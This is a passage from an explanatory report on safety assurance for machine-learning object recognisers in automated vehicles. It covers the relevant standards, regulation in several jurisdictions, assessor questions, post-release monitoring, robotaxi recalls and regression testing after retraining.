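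The example also has a gap in Intent. The network estimates both distance and angle, but the written requirements mention only the angle. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centre line and 15 metres to one side of it has an angle of zero, so a unit that reported the angle perfectly and the distance wrongly would comply. Paul and colleagues' Intent argument is meant to catch this kind of omission, although they present the requirements as illustrations and the gap is easy to fix.

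Car developers can adopt several parts of this approach directly. They can argue separately for each property, which gives unexpected behaviour a place in the safety case that it lacks in AMLAS. They can also process camera images the same way in training, testing and driving, and write planner requirements that limit the harm from the recogniser's errors.

The comparison between units transfers less well to object recognition. Each runway unit always produces two numbers, which software can easily compare across units. Recognisers produce lists of objects, and if three of them all miss a pedestrian, their lists match and the comparison raises no alarm. The runway images are also only 8 by 16 pixels after processing, or 128 numbers, compared with 6.2 million in a full camera frame. A runway has a centre line in a known place and normally no pedestrians during a landing.

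### What the standards require

Four documents bear on a recogniser in a car, and they cover different causes of harm.

| Standard | What it requires for a recogniser |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Control the risk from faults, such as a software bug or a memory error that corrupts a weight |
| ISO 21448 (2022), or SOTIF | Find conditions in which a fault-free recogniser leads to danger, reduce the risk, and watch for new ones after release |
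| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, argue that it is safe, and keep reviewing the argument |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Build a safety case for the whole vehicle that covers a prescribed set of topics |

A third edition of the software part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, will soon replace the 2018 text. The draft was out for comment among ISO's members.

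ISO 21448 fits recognisers best because it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and a network that misses a child has usually not broken down. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* illustrates the standard's model of cause and effect with an unfamiliar road sign that means "stop". The network has a weakness because its training images contained no such signs, and the sign triggers the weakness, so the network outputs the wrong class. Whether this is dangerous depends on which wrong class it outputs. If the network mistakes the sign for another one that also means "stop", the vehicle still stops. The standard requires developers to test the dangerous conditions they know about, search for ones they don't, and release the vehicle only when the remaining risk is acceptable. Borg and colleagues note that it covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate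 attacks.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has separate clauses on data sets, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation. One clause provides for periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and another for retraining a network and then validating, approving and deploying it again. The document concentrates on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. A developer who follows it still has to work out, for example, how many approaches are enough.

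UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It specifies the topics that a safety case must address, including the reliability of machine learning and sensing, but leaves the argument to the developers. Checking that a safety case covers every topic is therefore easy, but it proves little about whether the vehicle is safe. None of the four documents sets a maximum miss rate for stop signs or pedestrians.

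### What regulators require

In the United States, no federal agency approves a recogniser before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. It also orders companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. States add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits to test vehicles and to carry the public. A company can therefore operate robotaxis in parts of the country without showing a federal regulator its safety case.

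The European Union requires approval before release. Under a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer must give the approval authority a documented safety concept, submit to an audit of its safety management, pass tests and report on safety after release. The AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to these separate rules, but lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write future vehicle rules.

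Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, the same comparison that Paterson and colleagues suggest for missed stop signs. The government planned to introduce permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full authorisation scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for adoption that June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case and monitor their vehicles in service. Most of these rules concern the vehicle's behaviour and the manufacturer's processes, so the safety case is the only place an assessor might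 find evidence about the recogniser.

### Questions that defeat a weak case

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by four Bosch engineers, lists 14 weaknesses that can make a network unsafe. Nine came from an earlier paper, and the engineers revised and extended the list after comments from other specialists. It describes problems and leaves the remedies to each project, which makes it a good basis for an assessor's questions:

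| Concern in the catalogue | A question for the developers |
|---|---|
| Nobody can specify the ODD in full detail | What have test drivers met on the road that your list of conditions leaves out? |
| The data cover too little of the ODD | How many independent approaches support the claim in the worst condition? |
| The world changes | What has changed on these roads since you collected the images? |
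| Information leaks between data sets | How often have developers seen results on the verification images? |
| Labels are poor | How many objects did a fresh search find that the labels had missed? |
| The data are biased | What are the separate miss rates for children, wheelchair users and road workers? |
| The data come from a different source | Did the test images come from this camera, mounted in this position? |
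| Training choices have side effects | What got worse when you trained for rare cases? |
| Confidence scores are unreliable | Of the boxes scored 0.9 in bad weather, how many were right? |
| Small changes alter the output | For how long did the recogniser lose an object in plain view? |
| Nobody understands the network's reasons | What does it report if you erase the sign and leave the post? |
| Intention, specification and implementation differ | What is the worst recogniser that would pass your written requirement? |
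| Scores ignore danger | How many of the missed people were in the vehicle's path? |
| Behaviour in rare cases is unknown | Which rare cases have you not tested, and what would the vehicle do? |

A good answer to most of these questions is a number with a sample size or a dated document. Asking the question about bias would have revealed SMIRK's problem with the road worker, since the figures were already in its results. The catalogue covers only networks that process each image without memory of earlier ones, within a system whose sensors and purpose stay fixed, so it does not deal with end-to-end driving networks or a change of camera.

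### Looking for confirmation

Critics object that people who write safety cases set out to show that the system is safe, so they look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case should have identified the danger, but the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

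SMIRK shows that the problem can persist despite good intentions and independent testers. A team that had not helped develop the network ran the final tests, but its report still passed a result of 2.3% against a requirement of 1%. The testers belonged to the same project as the developers and worked towards the same conclusion.

Defenders reply that a good case records the arguments against it. Engineers call a specific reason for doubting a step in the case a defeater, for example "the 6,000 approaches passed only 30 different signs". The developers must answer it with evidence, weaken the claim or leave the doubt in the document. Paul and colleagues mention a 2025 study that used defeaters in this way for three learned systems. Publication also helps. Anyone can compare SMIRK's requirement with its results table because the team published more than its conclusion.

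This reply works only if somebody has a reason to look for defeaters. Developers under pressure to release a vehicle will tend to write down the doubts they can already answer. The assessor should therefore come from outside the project, have time to run new tests, and be able to delay the release. A useful check is whether any defeater led to a change in the vehicle. If none did, either the first design was exceptionally good or nobody searched hard for defeaters.

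### Watching the vehicle after release

Besides monitors on the vehicle, Paterson and colleagues call for offline monitoring, which looks for changes that make the requirements out of date. Their example is an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once it was in use, staff found a new hazard in which the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The team had to return to the hazard analysis, because testing against the existing requirements would not have revealed this hazard.

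A robotaxi company can measure its miss rate for stop signs by comparing the recogniser's reports with a map each time a vehicle passes a known sign. If 1,000 vehicles each pass 2,400 stop signs a year, the fleet passes about 46,000 a week, and a miss rate of 1 in 2,000 would produce about 23 misses. Chance would move the weekly count up or down by about 5. If the rate doubled, perhaps because cameras were ageing, the count would rise to about 46 and the company would notice within a week. Before release, a test of the same size would require 1,000 vehicles to drive for a week.

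The comparison cannot detect missed signs that are not on the map, such as the paddles that road workers hold. To find these, staff have to review recordings, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Complaints are useful but biased, since passengers notice a sudden stop much more readily than a missed stop sign at an empty junction.

### Robotaxi recalls

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall with NHTSA, even if it corrects the defect with a software update. The recalls below are from 2024 and 2025.

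| Recall | What happened | Kind of failure | Recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2024, 444 vehicles | Two vehicles hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle | Missing behaviour: the software predicted the wrong path | No |
| Waymo, June 2024, 672 vehicles | A vehicle hit a utility pole in an alley | Missing behaviour: the software rated the pole as unlikely to cause damage, and the map lacked a road edge | No |
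| Cruise, August 2024, 1,194 vehicles | Vehicles could brake hard unexpectedly | Unexpected behaviour | Not established |
| Waymo, May 2025, 1,212 vehicles | Vehicles could hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Missing behaviour | Possibly |
| Zoox, May 2025, 270 vehicles | A vehicle expected a car to keep moving when it was stopping | Missing behaviour in prediction | No |
| Zoox, later in May 2025, 270 vehicles | A vehicle moved again after an e-scooter rider had hit it and fallen beside it | Misunderstood requirement: the rules for moving off did not allow for a person on the ground | No |
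| Waymo, December 2025, 3,067 vehicles | Vehicles could drive past school buses that had stopped for children | Missing behaviour | Not established |

The recall over chains and gates is the most likely to have involved a recognition failure, because a chain is only a few pixels thick at a distance and the recogniser may have missed it. But the vehicle would also have crashed if the software had detected the chain and judged it harmless, as happened with the pole. In some of the school bus incidents, the vehicle slowed or stopped and then drove on, which suggests that it had detected the bus. It may have failed to recognise the flashing lights or the extended stop sign, or applied the wrong rule about when to continue.

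At least four of the seven recalls were for failures in prediction or planning, which a better recogniser would not have prevented. Recognition may still be no safer than those parts of the vehicle. Waymo and Zoox use several kinds of sensor, which can hide a camera's misses, and missing a sign at an empty junction causes no crash to investigate. Recalls also depend on what companies and regulators notice, so the table cannot be used to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs.

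### Retraining without losing what worked

Developers usually fix a recognition failure by adding images of the missed object and retraining the network. The retrained network may then fail on cases that the old one handled, as the retrained internet-traffic network did, and this may not be visible in the average score. Suppose the old network misses 12 of 3,000 recorded approaches to signs and the new one misses 9. The new network might have found 10 of the 12 signs that the old one missed, but missed 7 that the old one found. If those 7 were all paddles held by road workers, the update would have made roadworks more dangerous.

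A regression test looks for such losses by running both networks on the same recordings and listing every approach that only the old one handled correctly. Developers need three sets of recordings:

- Past failures, including each one that led to a recall or complaint, show whether the repair worked and whether old faults have come back.
- A fixed set of ordinary approaches reveals losses of the kind just described.
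- A fresh set that no developer has seen supports the claim about the miss rate. The other two cannot, because developers learn from them with every release.

Recordings are enough to test the recogniser by itself. But if an update makes the vehicle brake earlier, later scenes will differ from the recording, so developers need simulation or road tests to check the whole vehicle.

Developers also need enough tests to show that a repair worked. Suppose a vehicle fails in 1 of every 50 encounters with a school bus. Even if an update changed nothing, the vehicle would have a 36% chance of completing the next 50 encounters without a failure. Over about 150 encounters, that chance falls to 5%. In Austin, Texas, the school district reported that Waymo vehicles continued to pass stopped buses after the company updated its software.

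Developers have to reopen different parts of the safety case depending on what they change. If they fit a new camera, the old images may no longer be relevant, so they return to stage 3 of AMLAS and repeat everything after it. Lowering the detection threshold leaves the network unchanged but alters the number of missed and false detections, so they repeat verification. If they add a class or move to a new city, they return to stage 1, because the hazards may differ. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to every update, including one that only replaces a software library.

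Frequent updates make this process harder to keep up. If a company releases a new network every month and needs 6,000 fresh approaches without a miss for each release, it has to collect 72,000 a year. Developers can reuse the hazard analysis and the labelling guide from the previous version if nothing relevant has changed, but they will also be tempted to reuse test results, which apply only to the network that was tested.
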